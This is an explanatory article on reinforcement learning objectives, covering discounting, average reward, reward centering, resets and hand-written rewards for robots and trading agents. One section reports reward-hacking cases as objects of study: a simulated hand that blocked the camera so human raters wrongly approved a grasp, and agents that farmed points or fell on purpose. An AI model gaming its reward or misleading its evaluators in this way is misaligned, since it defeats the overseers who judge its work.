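# Human feedback and long-run reward in reinforcement learning for robots and financial agents

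## Agents, rewards and the two settings

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it as much reward as possible. At each step the agent receives an observation of its surroundings and picks an action. It then receives a new observation and a reward, which is a number that scores what just happened. This loop often repeats millions of times. The agent is never told which action was right, unlike a network in supervised learning, which learns to copy correct answers that people supply. Reinforcement learning produced the Go and poker programs that beat the best human players. Researchers now apply it to robots and trading programs, and in both settings someone has to decide what the reward measures.

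The first of two examples is a robot that packs boxes all day. It folds a flat sheet of cardboard into a box, sticks on a label, sets the box in a crate and starts on the next sheet. The company Physical Intelligence has trained a robot for this job in a factory. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-armed machine with three cameras that carries out 50 joint and gripper commands a second and has 600 seconds to finish a box.

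The other example is an agent that manages a portfolio with no closing date, such as a university's endowment. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Halperin, Kolm and Ritter, 2025), a guide for investment managers, outlines such an agent. It observes its current holdings, recent price changes and economic indicators. Its action is a set of target weights, the share of the money to hold in each asset over the next period. Its reward is typically a measure of gain after trading costs, adjusted for risk.

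### The vocabulary

The standard formal model of the loop is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the current state holds everything from the past that is relevant to the future. Real agents rarely see the full state. A camera misses the far side of the box, and a trader cannot see other people's hidden orders.

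The rule by which the agent acts is its policy, usually a neural network:

$$\pi(a \mid s)$$

This is the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. What training tries to increase is the return, the total of future rewards from step $t$ on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

An agent's return is a sum of rewards, whatever those rewards measure, whereas in finance "return" means the percentage gain on an investment.

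The symbol $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step it lies in the future:

$$\text{weight of a reward } k \text{ steps ahead} = \gamma^k$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma$, a steady reward of 1 per step has a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. With $\gamma = 0.99$ that is 100 steps, or two seconds for a robot that moves 50 times a second and nearly five months for an agent that trades once a day. Interpreting a discount factor therefore requires knowing how long a step is.

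The value function, or critic, estimates the return to expect from a state if the agent goes on following its policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

The advantage compares one action with the policy's average behaviour in the same state:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a] - V^\pi(s)$$

The box-packing robot shows how these fit together. Amin and colleagues give it a reward of −1 for every step before the end, 0 for finishing successfully, and a large negative number for failing, and they do not discount future rewards. For attempts that succeed, the value of a state is then minus the number of steps left. Suppose a half-folded box usually needs 400 more steps, giving it a value of −400. The arm spends 10 steps on a neat fold, after which about 350 remain. The advantage of that fold is −10 − 350 + 400 = 40, or forty steps better than usual. Many algorithms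 train a policy and a critic together in this way, and make actions with positive advantage more likely. The critic is used for credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions caused a later reward.

### Tasks that end and tasks that do not

An episodic task consists of separate attempts, each ending in a reset to a starting state. A continuing task has no natural end, and every later reward counts. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, count portfolio management among the continuing tasks because the designer does not control the market and so cannot reset it.

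The robot's task can be treated as episodic or continuing. Amin and colleagues treat each box as an episode, which is convenient for training, but a factory manager cares about the whole shift. If the arm jams a finished box crookedly into the crate, the episode may still count as a success, even though the next five boxes take longer because of it. A return that stops at the end of the episode leaves out that delay. Continuing tasks can still include resets. Wan and colleagues give the example of a house-cleaning robot that, when trapped by cables, can ask someone to carry it back to its charging dock. The reset is then another action, with a penalty attached.

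The undiscounted sum of rewards in an unending task can grow without limit, so designers either discount future rewards or use the average reward, which is the long-run reward per step.

### Where the reward comes from

Often a designer writes a formula that scores every step. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, takes a standard simulated walking robot as its example: the reward combines a bonus for staying up, a term for forward movement and a charge for effort. Financial rewards have a similar build. Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making*, a review of 167 articles, give the general shape as a weighted sum:

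$$r = w_1 \cdot \text{gain} - w_2 \cdot \text{risk} - w_3 \cdot \text{cost} + w_4 \cdot \text{compliance}$$

The designer picks the weights. They are effectively a guess about how much risk the client would accept for a percentage point of gain, since there is no market price for that trade-off.

A reward can also be a measured outcome, such as the day's profit or whether the box ended up in the crate. Such a reward depends less on a designer's guesses, but it arrives late and gives little detail about what went right or wrong. For robots, "measured" is also slightly too strong a word, because the success labels that Amin and colleagues use come from people who judge the attempts.

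The remaining source of reward is human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people's judgements of behaviour supply the reward or part of the training signal. In the most common form, people compare two short clips of behaviour and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices through a simple statistical model of preference, and its predictions then serve as the reward. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a process that alternates between updating the reward model with people's answers to new queries and training the policy further. RLHF is most clearly appealing when nobody can write down a formula for the reward. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that helps people around the house, for which it is hard to think of a suitable reward.

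Human judgement can also bypass the reward. When an operator takes over the box-packing robot to rescue a bad attempt, Amin and colleagues' method marks all of the operator's actions as better than usual, whatever the critic estimates.

### What the robot and the portfolio have in common

Both agents work over long stretches of time and may not discover a mistake until much later. Halperin and colleagues note that a hedge, a position bought as protection against losses, may pay off only in a crash months later. A weak crease in the cardboard may show only when the box gives way in a lorry. Trial and error is also expensive. Hoque and colleagues note that a financial agent's experiments cost real money, and Halperin and colleagues consider training in a live market impractical, so most financial agents learn from simulators or old data. The robot can practise on real cardboard, but for some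 of its practice an expert operator watches and can step in.

The two settings are difficult in different ways. For the robot, it is hard to judge whether the job went well. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of picking up a mug. Contact between the gripper and the mug does not establish that the grasp is secure, so the robot needs to observe the mug held and lifted before it moves on. Whether a box has clean folds and a straight label is even harder to express as a number. However, the robot's environment is mostly stable. The sheets of cardboard bend and stick together, so no two attempts are identical, but friction and gravity work the same way from day to day.

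Profit, by contrast, can be measured to the cent from an account statement. But a month's profit is a poor measure of how good the decisions were, because so much of it comes from price moves that nobody could have predicted. The market also changes as regulation, technology and the behaviour of other participants change. Unlike the cardboard a robot handles, it also reacts to the agent. A large order moves the price against whoever places it, and a strategy that makes money attracts imitators.

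### When the reward differs from the goal

The true objective is what the designers want. The proxy reward is the measurable stand-in on which they train the agent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward misspecification in terms of order: a proxy is misspecified if it fails to rank behaviours as the true objective would. By that standard most practical rewards are probably misspecified somewhere, and often this does no harm, because the agent never gets to the situations where the rankings disagree. Reward hacking is what happens when it does get there, and training raises the proxy reward while lowering the true objective. (Skalse and colleagues gave the idea a formal definition in 2022.)

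An early example comes from a 2017 experiment with a simulated robot hand, retold in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such incidents. People watched the hand on a screen from a single camera angle and judged whether it was grasping an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it looked like a grasp, and the people approved. Their approval of the image was a proxy for the true objective, which was to grasp the object. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

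Plain profit is one possible proxy for the portfolio agent. Halperin and colleagues warn that standard reinforcement learning maximises only the expected total and ignores the spread of outcomes around it, so profit alone is often an inadequate reward. For example, a cautious strategy might gain 0.3% every month, while another that sells insurance against market crashes gains 1% in 99 months out of 100 and loses 60% in the remaining month. Selling insurance averages 0.99 − 0.60 = 0.39% a month, so training on profit favours it, although hardly any endowment would want it. A common repair is to subtract a penalty for variance. This helps, but Halperin and colleagues note the known flaw that variance penalises unusually good months as well as bad ones.

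### Three causes of bad behaviour

An agent can perform badly because its reward is faulty, because it learned poorly, or because the world has changed since training. These problems need different remedies. For example, the insurance-selling agent has a faulty reward, so more training would only make it better at selling insurance.

The typical sign of a wrong reward is that the agent scores highly but its designers are unhappy with what it does. In the best-known case, which Dharna and colleagues also retell, an agent trained on the points in a boat-racing game found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. Nobody could have spotted this from the scoring rule alone, because it depended on where the targets were and on their reappearing. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement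 Learning* (2026) sensibly advises logging the real measures of the task separately from the training reward.

It is harder to show that an agent has learned poorly from a correct reward, because that requires knowing how much reward it could have earned. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) studied a simulated broker who takes orders from clients and trades in the open market to manage the resulting stock of shares. The game has a mathematical solution that gives the best action in every state, so they could compare an agent against it. They derived the reward exactly from the broker's payoff, leaving out the unpredictable part of price moves, and trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm. The solution earned 0.13 on average, while the better of the two PPO agents lost 7.06.

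The network was probably not too small. The same kind of network copied the solution's actions fairly well when the researchers trained it on them directly, in a simpler version of the game without random client orders. The critic seems a more likely cause. Its values were good enough to separate good states from poor ones, but when Wong and Campajola compared pairs of nearby actions in 120 test states, its ranking matched simulation only 51.7% of the time, which is about chance. The advantages that PPO needs were therefore close to noise.

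Wan and colleagues ran four standard algorithms on five simulated robot tasks without resets. On three of the tasks, every algorithm failed to learn a reasonable policy in most runs. Results were much better overall when they added occasional random resets without changing the rewards.

Wong and Campajola's game also isolates the effect of a change in the world. They took the best possible policy for one level of trading cost, halved the cost, and let the broker keep using that policy. The broker earned 0.296, while a policy recalculated for the new cost earned 0.530. Using PPO to adjust the old policy to the lower cost recovered 2.22% of the gap. Raising the cost by half, by contrast, did almost no damage.

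A change of surroundings can also expose a flaw that an agent already had. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation, in which a deployed agent pursues a goal that conflicts with the one its training objective encoded. If the crate always stood on a yellow mark during training, a robot that had learned to put boxes on the mark would earn full reward until someone moved the crate. The reward would be correct, and no training score would reveal the problem.

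These causes are difficult to separate outside a solved game. If a live portfolio agent loses money for three months, its reward may have ignored a risk, its critic may be poor, or the market may have changed. A loss over three months could also easily be due to chance.

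## Adding up reward in tasks that never end

Even if every reward is correct, an agent can learn the wrong behaviour because of how its designer adds the rewards up. A task with no end has no final total, so the choice between discounting and averaging can affect which policy counts as best.

### Discounted return and average reward

The usual choice is the discounted return, which has an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The weight on future rewards shrinks gradually rather than dropping to zero at that horizon. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its undiscounted value, and one 500 steps away counts for less than 1%.

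Discounting can reflect a real preference, since the owner of a dollar today can invest it. But the discount factors common in training are much too strong for that. For an agent that trades once a day, $\gamma = 0.99$ makes a dollar a year from now worth about 8 cents, while an interest rate of 5% would make it worth 95. In practice the discount factor is mostly there to keep the sum finite and the learning manageable. (It matters again when designers infer a reward from people's choices, because they must assume how far ahead those people were looking.)

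The alternative is the average reward, which weighs a reward in ten years the same as one today:

$$\bar r(\pi) = \lim_{N \to \infty} \frac{1}{N}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} r_t\right]$$

The long-run growth rate of an investor's wealth is an average reward of this kind, where each period's reward is the logarithm of that period's growth factor.

A policy has a single average reward only if that average does not depend on where the agent starts. This condition fails if some mistakes are permanent. Wan and colleagues give the example of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that cannot stand up again once it has fallen. A bankrupt fund similarly cannot recover.

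### A short loop and a long loop

Suppose an agent stands at a junction between two loops. The short loop takes one step and pays 1. The long loop takes ten steps and pays nothing until the last one, which pays 15. Both lead back to the junction. The long loop is better on average, at 1.5 per step against 1. The discounted values of going round the same loop forever are:

$$V_{\text{short}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \qquad\qquad V_{\text{long}} = \frac{15\,\gamma^9}{1-\gamma^{10}}$$

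| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Short loop | Long loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 steps | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| 0.92 | 12.5 steps | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 20.0 | 23.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 100.0 | 143.3 |

With a discount factor of 0.90, the agent takes the short loop every time and earns a third less reward than it could. Its preference switches near 0.92.

The switching point depends on the task. If the long loop takes 100 steps and gives a reward of 150 at the end, its average reward per step is still 1.5, but the switching point moves to about 0.992. An agent with the common discount factor of 0.99 would then choose the wrong loop.

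### Differential values and Blackwell optimality

The average reward is the same for every state, so it cannot tell an agent which state to aim for. Average-reward methods therefore use differential values. The differential value of a state is the total amount by which future rewards exceed or fall short of the average:

$$\tilde V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \big(r_t - \bar r(\pi)\big) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

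(In a strictly repeating loop this sum oscillates forever, and mathematicians use the average of its running totals.)

On the long loop, each unrewarded step falls 1.5 short of the average reward, so the state after it must have a value 1.5 higher than the state before it. After nine such steps, the agent is in a state whose value is 13.5 higher than the junction's. The last step gives a reward of 15, which is 13.5 above average, and returns the agent to the junction. One trip round the short loop gives a reward of 1, which is 0.5 below average, and also ends at the junction, so no gain in state value offsets the shortfall. The agent should therefore keep to the long loop, and this comparison needs no discount factor.

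David Blackwell linked the two approaches in 1962. In a task with finitely many states and actions, some policy is optimal for every discount factor above a critical value, and that policy also maximises the average reward. Such a policy is called Blackwell-optimal. In the first loop example, taking the long loop is Blackwell-optimal, and the critical value is about 0.92.

### Does discounting define a best policy?

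Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that discounting has a deeper flaw in continuing tasks. An optimisation problem needs a score that gives every candidate one number. The usual definition of a discounted optimum has no such score. It asks for a policy that does at least as well as every other policy in every state:

$$V^{\pi^*}(s) \ge V^{\pi}(s) \quad \text{for all states } s \text{ and policies } \pi$$

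If the agent can store a separate choice for each state in a table, there is always a policy that is best in every state. But real tasks have too many states for a table, so designers use function approximation, such as a neural network or some other compact formula. A network of limited size cannot represent every policy, and it usually cannot represent the one that is best in every state.

There may be no best policy among those that remain. Suppose a small network cannot distinguish dry cardboard from damp, so the robot has to fold both with the same force. A gentle fold gives a value of 100 from the dry state and 60 from the damp one, while a firm fold gives 90 and 80. Neither fold is better in both states, so the definition gives no way to choose between them.

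The obvious repair is to average the values over states, but then someone has to pick the weights. Weights based on the starting states favour the first moments of the agent's life, although it may never see those states again. It seems more sensible to weight each state by how often the policy visits it, but Naik and colleagues show that the discount factor then cancels out. If the current state follows the policy's long-run distribution, so does the next one, and the one after that. The expected reward is therefore $\bar r(\pi)$ at every future step, and the weighted value is:

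$$\bar r(\pi)\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{\bar r(\pi)}{1-\gamma}$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the same for all policies, so ranking them by this score is the same as ranking them by average reward.

A discounted algorithm may still fail to maximise average reward. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the discounted value of each action in each state and chooses the action with the highest value. In the loop example with $\gamma = 0.90$, it would learn to take the short loop.

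One reply is to accept the starting-state weights. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, write the discounted objective this way, which gives each policy a single number. The title of the 2019 paper is therefore too strong as a general claim, though it holds for the every-state definition. One can still object that starting-state weights measure the wrong thing, and for a long shift this objection is serious. A robot that acts 50 times a second takes 1.44 million steps in eight hours, and $\gamma = 0.99$ would score it almost entirely on the first ten seconds.

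Another reply, based on Blackwell's result, is to raise the discount factor above the critical value, but nobody knows that value in advance because it depends on how long actions in the task take to have consequences. Naik and colleagues add that most algorithms for learning discounted values become unstable as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and Zhang and Ross describe the same instability in deep reinforcement learning.

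Average reward also has a weakness, because it ignores what happens in any finite stretch of time. A fund that loses money for ten years and then earns 1.5 a day forever has the same average reward as one that earns 1.5 a day from the start. Under Blackwell optimality, the second fund is better, because the ten years of losses reduce the first fund's discounted total at every discount factor below 1.

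Zhang and Ross trained on average reward directly. They started from TRPO, an ancestor of PPO that limits how far each update can move the policy. A mathematical bound justifies that limit by guaranteeing that the policy improves, but Zhang and Ross proved that the bound becomes useless as $\gamma$ approaches 1. They derived a new bound that depends on how quickly the agent can get from one state to another. The resulting algorithm did significantly better than TRPO on the hardest simulated robot tasks.

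A more modest approach is to keep the discounted algorithms, treat $\gamma$ as a setting to tune, and judge the result by its average reward. Reward centering is one example.

### Reward centering

Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, begin by splitting the discounted value of a state into three parts:

$$V^\gamma_\pi(s) = \frac{\bar r(\pi)}{1-\gamma} + \tilde V_\pi(s) + e^\gamma_\pi(s)$$

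A state's discounted value is the sum of a constant that is the same for every state, the state's differential value, and an error that shrinks to zero as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1. In an example loop through three states, A, B and C, the step from A to B gives a reward of 3 and the other two steps give 0, so the average reward is 1 per step.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted value, $\gamma = 0.8$ | 6.15 | 3.93 | 4.92 |
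| Discounted value, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 |
| The same without the constant, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 1.01 | −1.01 | −0.01 |
| Differential value | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Only the differences between states' values matter for choosing actions. At a discount factor of 0.99, the values of A and B differ by about 2, on top of a constant of 100, so a 1% error in the critic's estimates is half the size of the difference. At 0.999 the constant is 1,000 and the difference is still about 2, so a 1% error is five times the difference. The critic also has to learn the constant separately for each state, or at least each region of states, which takes time.

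The solution is to estimate the average reward once and subtract it from every reward. An ordinary critic learns from the temporal-difference (TD) error. This is the gap between its estimate for a state and a better estimate that it can make one step later, using the reward it received and the value of the next state. With centering, the TD error becomes:

$$\delta = r - \bar R + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

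Here $\bar R$ is the current estimate of the average reward. The algorithm then uses the same error for two updates, with step sizes $\alpha$ and $\eta\alpha$:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta \qquad\qquad \bar R \leftarrow \bar R + \eta\,\alpha\,\delta$$

If results keep exceeding the critic's predictions, the estimate of the average reward goes up. In the three-state loop, suppose all estimates start at zero, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$. The step from A to B gives a reward of 3, so the error is 3, and both $V(A)$ and $\bar R$ rise to 0.3. The step from B to C gives no reward, so the error is −0.3. That lowers $V(B)$ to −0.03 and $\bar R$ to 0.27, so after two steps $V(A)$ is already higher than $V(B)$.

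A plain running average of the rewards is simpler, but it estimates the average reward of the policy that collected the data, which may differ from the target policy, the one the agent is learning about. In one test, Naik and colleagues collected data with a policy that moved towards the higher-reward end of a row of seven states more often than the target policy did. The running average settled around 0.5, while the TD version came much closer to the target policy's true average of 0.25.

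Centering also helped Q-learning on a task in which the agent admits jobs to a set of servers. As $\gamma$ approached 1, performance got worse without centering but not with it. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the learned values were around 1,434 without centering and 0.51 with it.

Centering is not safe in episodic tasks. If an agent gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal, the average reward is −1, and subtracting it makes every reward zero. All policies then look equally good, including those that never reach the goal. The box-packing robot also gets −1 per step, so centering would remove its incentive to finish quickly.

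### Large discount factors and reward offsets in bigger tasks

Wan and colleagues tested these ideas on a larger scale. They built 15 continuing tasks from standard simulated robots: five without resets, five with automatic resets after a fall or a flip, and five in which the agent chose when to reset. They also used six Atari games. On the robot tasks they ran PPO and three algorithms that learn from stored past experience (DDPG, TD3 and SAC), usually for 3 million steps, ten runs each. They compared the final reward per step with that of a random policy, so a change of −100% means that the trained agent did no better than random.

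Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 usually hurt performance. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot that has to run forward, performance with automatic resets fell by 42% to 75%, depending on the algorithm. The main exception was Swimmer without resets, where TD3 and SAC improved by about 700%, but from a low base, because neither had learned to swim properly at 0.99.

Adding 100 to every reward did even more damage. In a continuing task, this doesn't change which policy is best, since every policy's average reward rises by 100. But at $\gamma = 0.99$ it adds 10,000 to every value the critic must learn. Final performance fell in 59 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm. On Humanoid with automatic resets, three of the four algorithms ended up worse than random. This matters when writing rewards by hand, because a fixed bonus per step is common and acts as the same kind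 of offset.

Centering fixed the offset problem almost completely. For SAC on the same Humanoid task, it reduced the loss from adding 100 from 114% to 3%. With a discount factor of 0.999, it reduced the loss from 68% to 9%. In the unmodified tasks, the average gain from centering was 51% for DDPG, 22% for TD3, 158% for SAC and 9% for PPO. The SAC average is misleading because nearly all of it comes from a 2,273% gain on Swimmer, without which the average is about 7%.

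Centering did not help in a task where a humanoid has to stand up from the floor without resets. SAC lost about half its performance there with a discount factor of 0.999, whether or not rewards were centered. None of the algorithms had solved that task to begin with, and a better critic helps little if the agent never finds the right behaviour. Wan and colleagues still recommend tuning the discount factor on complex tasks, whereas smaller experiments in 2024 had suggested that centering made values close to 1 safe.

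The estimate of the average reward can go wrong in deep networks. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, point out that the TD error can mean either the difference between the critic's prediction and its target, or the change in the prediction after an update, divided by the step size. The two are equal when predictions are stored in a table, but they differ in a network because one update changes the predictions for many states at once. The proofs that the average-reward estimate converges rely on the second meaning, while standard code uses the first. In an average-reward version of Q-learning tested on the Atari game Breakout, the estimate could diverge with the first meaning and was much more stable with the second. For reward centering, tested on Pong, both versions were stable and the second scored higher. The evidence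 is limited because each algorithm was tested on only one game, but the change is easy to try.

### When the agent keeps earning after a fall

The way a designer adds up rewards also determines how much a failure counts against the agent. Wan and colleagues trained each algorithm twice on the tasks with automatic resets. One version counted only the reward up to the next fall, as in an episodic task. The other also counted the reward after the fall, with a penalty of 10 per fall.

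For SAC on Humanoid, counting the later reward raised the average reward from 6.16 to 8.01 per step, but it also raised falls from 1.4 to about 164 per 10,000 steps. The extra falls were worth it under the reward as written. Over 10,000 steps, penalties for falling came to about 1,640 points, while the robot earned about 80,000 points overall. The episodic version didn't need a large penalty because a fall ended the sum of rewards. At 6 points per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, losing all later reward is equivalent to a penalty of about 600 points.

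Raising the fall penalty from 1 to 100 cut SAC's falls on Humanoid from about 215 to 2 per 10,000 steps. Its reward, leaving out the penalties, barely changed, from 7.64 to 7.61, so the falls had not been necessary for running fast. The higher penalty worked less well for other combinations of algorithm and robot. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it cut DDPG's reward from 7.13 to 4.60 without reducing its falls.

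Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, found a similar problem with Hopper. As is usual for walking robots, its standard reward includes a constant bonus for every step without a fall. An SAC agent trained on the continuing version often earned a higher average reward than one trained on the episodic version by diving forward, falling, being put back on its foot and diving again. When Farrahi and Mahmood replaced the constant bonus with a penalty of 500 per fall, the continuing agent hopped as well as the episodic one.

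On real machines, recovering from a failure takes time. *ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) studies a one-tenth-scale car that learns to drive fast around a track. After a crash, a fixed controller backs the car away from the wall, and driving resumes within seconds. The reward is the car's speed minus a collision penalty that grows with the speed of impact. Standard training treats the crash as the end of an episode and gives the crashing action no credit for anything that happens later. This adds a second collision penalty that the designers never wrote. The penalty is larger when recovery is fast, because ending the episode then discards more driving time.

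ReBound instead treats the crash and the recovery as one long step. If this step lasts $L$ time steps, the critic's target for the crashing action is:

$$y = r + \gamma^{L} \max_{a'} Q(s_{\text{recovered}}, a')$$

$Q$ is the critic's estimate of the return after taking a given action in a given state. The average recovery took 38 steps, and $0.99^{38}$ is about 0.68, so a crash reduces the later value by roughly a third, in addition to the explicit penalty. The method also uses reward centering, adjusted for steps of different lengths.

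On a simulated copy of the laboratory track, ReBound crashed in 3% of test runs, against 70% for standard training with the same base algorithm, even though it penalizes crashing less. It also earned 139.7 points per run, against 52.9. Honda and colleagues attribute this to the values the critic has to learn. In standard training, the true value falls sharply just before a crash, and the network smooths out the drop exactly where accuracy matters most. ReBound's target dips only slightly there, so the network can fit it. Both parts of the method were needed, since ReBound without centering crashed in half of the test runs.

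The results for the car and the Humanoid seem to conflict on whether counting later reward leads to more failures, probably because their recovery times differ. The Humanoid is back on its feet one step after a fall, while the car spends dozens of steps recovering without reward. Honda and colleagues also tested a version that counted later reward but treated the car's recovery as a single step. It drove so aggressively that it crashed in every test run on all three simulated tracks.

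The evidence from the physical car is weaker because each method had only one training run. ReBound averaged 2.00 metres per second when driving continued through crashes, against 1.36 for standard training. When the researchers built ReBound into SAC instead, it helped on two simulated tracks but reduced the return on the third from 256.5 to 186.8. The method also assumes that every crash is recoverable, which is reasonable for a small car between soft walls.

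### Steps of different lengths

Trading decisions also vary in length. One position may last minutes and the next several days, so the natural objective is total reward divided by total time. Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* that existing ways of estimating this rate go wrong when rewards or durations change over time. They propose a modified harmonic mean of the rates of individual steps, and report better results than earlier algorithms on Bitcoin trading data.

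The proposed harmonic mean equals total reward divided by total time only under a special condition on how rewards and durations vary together, as the paper's theorem shows. A trader who makes $1 in one hour and $9 in the next has earned an average of $5 an hour, but the harmonic mean is $1.80. The harmonic mean gives little weight to rare large gains, which may be useful in a volatile market. But this makes it a more cautious objective, so a good result with it does not show that it estimates the average reward better.

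### Learning without resets

Resets also help an agent explore. When Wan and colleagues added random resets, SAC's final performance rose by 201% on the standing-up task and by 150% on Ant, but changed little on two simpler arm tasks. These figures are for the best of three reset rates, so they somewhat overstate the benefit.

Resets help partly by freeing agents that are stuck. The humanoid on the floor stayed in nearly the same position for long stretches, although it was physically able to get up, and a reset moved it somewhere new. Resets also keep the agent in familiar states. Swimmer is a snake-like robot whose front angle can keep growing as it turns, so without resets the network kept receiving values it had not been trained on. Wrapping the angle so that a full turn brought it back to the same number improved DDPG, TD3 and SAC by between 347% and 1,608%, without any change to the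 physics.

Letting the agent decide when to reset gave mixed results. PPO did better this way on two tasks, but all four algorithms did considerably worse on Humanoid. DDPG scored below a random policy with automatic resets.

Farrahi and Mahmood looked for the cause of such failures in a simulated two-jointed arm that reaches for a series of targets. With a reset every 50 steps, SAC learned the task. Without resets, it failed or learned much more slowly in most of the ten runs, and the arm often sat still or pressed against a joint limit. Their experiments suggest that the critic is the cause. It seems to give a few states much higher values than the rest, and the policy then keeps choosing actions that don't reach new states.

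Two remedies worked in simulation. The first, layer normalisation, rescales the signals inside the critic network and keeps its outputs from spreading too far apart. The second compares the agent's reward across consecutive blocks of 100 steps. Whenever a block is no better than the one before, this method puts a fixed weight on randomness in the policy's training objective, which makes the arm more likely to try different actions.

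Only the second remedy worked on a real robot arm, which had to keep a falling on-screen ball above a line. With layer normalisation alone, the arm kept triggering its emergency stop, and the researchers had to abandon those runs. Combining the two remedies also failed. Each result comes from a single run, so the ranking could easily change with more trials.

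## Rewards written by hand for robots

The methods for adding up reward all assume that the reward is already defined. An engineer usually writes a walking robot's reward as a weighted sum, with a separate term for each thing the robot should do or avoid.

### A walking reward, term by term

A typical example comes from Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They trained a simulated humanoid to run at a commanded speed and turning rate. Its controller acts 100 times a second, and the basic reward for each step is the sum of these terms:

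| Term | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10 | Closeness to the commanded speed, from 0 to 1 |
| Turning | 5 | Closeness to the commanded turning rate, from 0 to 1 |
| Energy | −0.0001 | Sum of the squared joint torques |
| Smoothness | −0.001 and −0.0001 | How abruptly the joint commands change |
| Strain | −0.01 and −10 | Torques and joints close to their limits |
| Falling | −100 | 1 if the robot tips over, hits itself or moves wildly, otherwise 0 |

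The terms have different units, so a worked trade-off shows their relative importance better than their weights do. The speed term is $10\,e^{-\text{error}^2/0.5}$, so a robot that is 0.4 metres per second off its commanded speed gets about 7.3 points instead of 10. Suppose it could remove the error by doubling the torque in each of its ten leg joints from 30 to 60 newton metres. The energy penalty would rise from 0.9 to 3.6, which almost exactly cancels the gain. With an energy weight ten times larger, the penalty would rise by 27 points. The speed term can never exceed 10, so the robot would get more reward by running at the wrong speed.

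The penalty of 100 for falling is only a small part of the total reward lost in a fall. A fall also ends the attempt, as in the episodic version of Humanoid, which can forfeit up to 1,500 points of later reward at up to 15 points per step.

The trade-offs differ a lot between robots. *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists 16 terms for a small humanoid. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) uses several of the same terms for a four-legged robot, but its penalty for jerky actions is four times as large relative to the speed term. Engineers mostly find such ratios by tuning. Each extra term makes tuning harder, and humanoid rewards often have more than 20, according to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025). That project added a term only when the robot needed it.

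Weights can also change during training. *Hold My Beer* (2025), which trains a humanoid to walk while keeping its hand steady, multiplies all the negative reward terms by an adjustable factor, so the robot can learn the task first and learn to move smoothly later.

### Sparse and dense rewards

A sparse reward depends only on the outcome, for example 1 if the box ends up in the crate and 0 otherwise. A dense reward gives information at nearly every step, as the running reward does. Sparse rewards are usually closer to what the designer wants, but they are hard to learn from when the task is long. The box-packing robot can take 30,000 steps before it receives any feedback on whether it succeeded. If packing has five stages and an untrained robot gets through each by luck one time in ten, it will succeed about once in 100,000 attempts. At ten minutes per attempt, that is almost two years of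 practice for a single reward. With a reward for each completed stage, it would receive a reward in about one attempt out of ten.

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots on 12 tabletop tasks, such as picking up objects or inserting a plug. The robots succeeded 17% of the time with a sparse reward and 74% of the time with the dense rewards that came with the benchmark.

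### The bicycle that rode in circles

Reward shaping adds extra reward to the true reward to guide learning. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected the bonus while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

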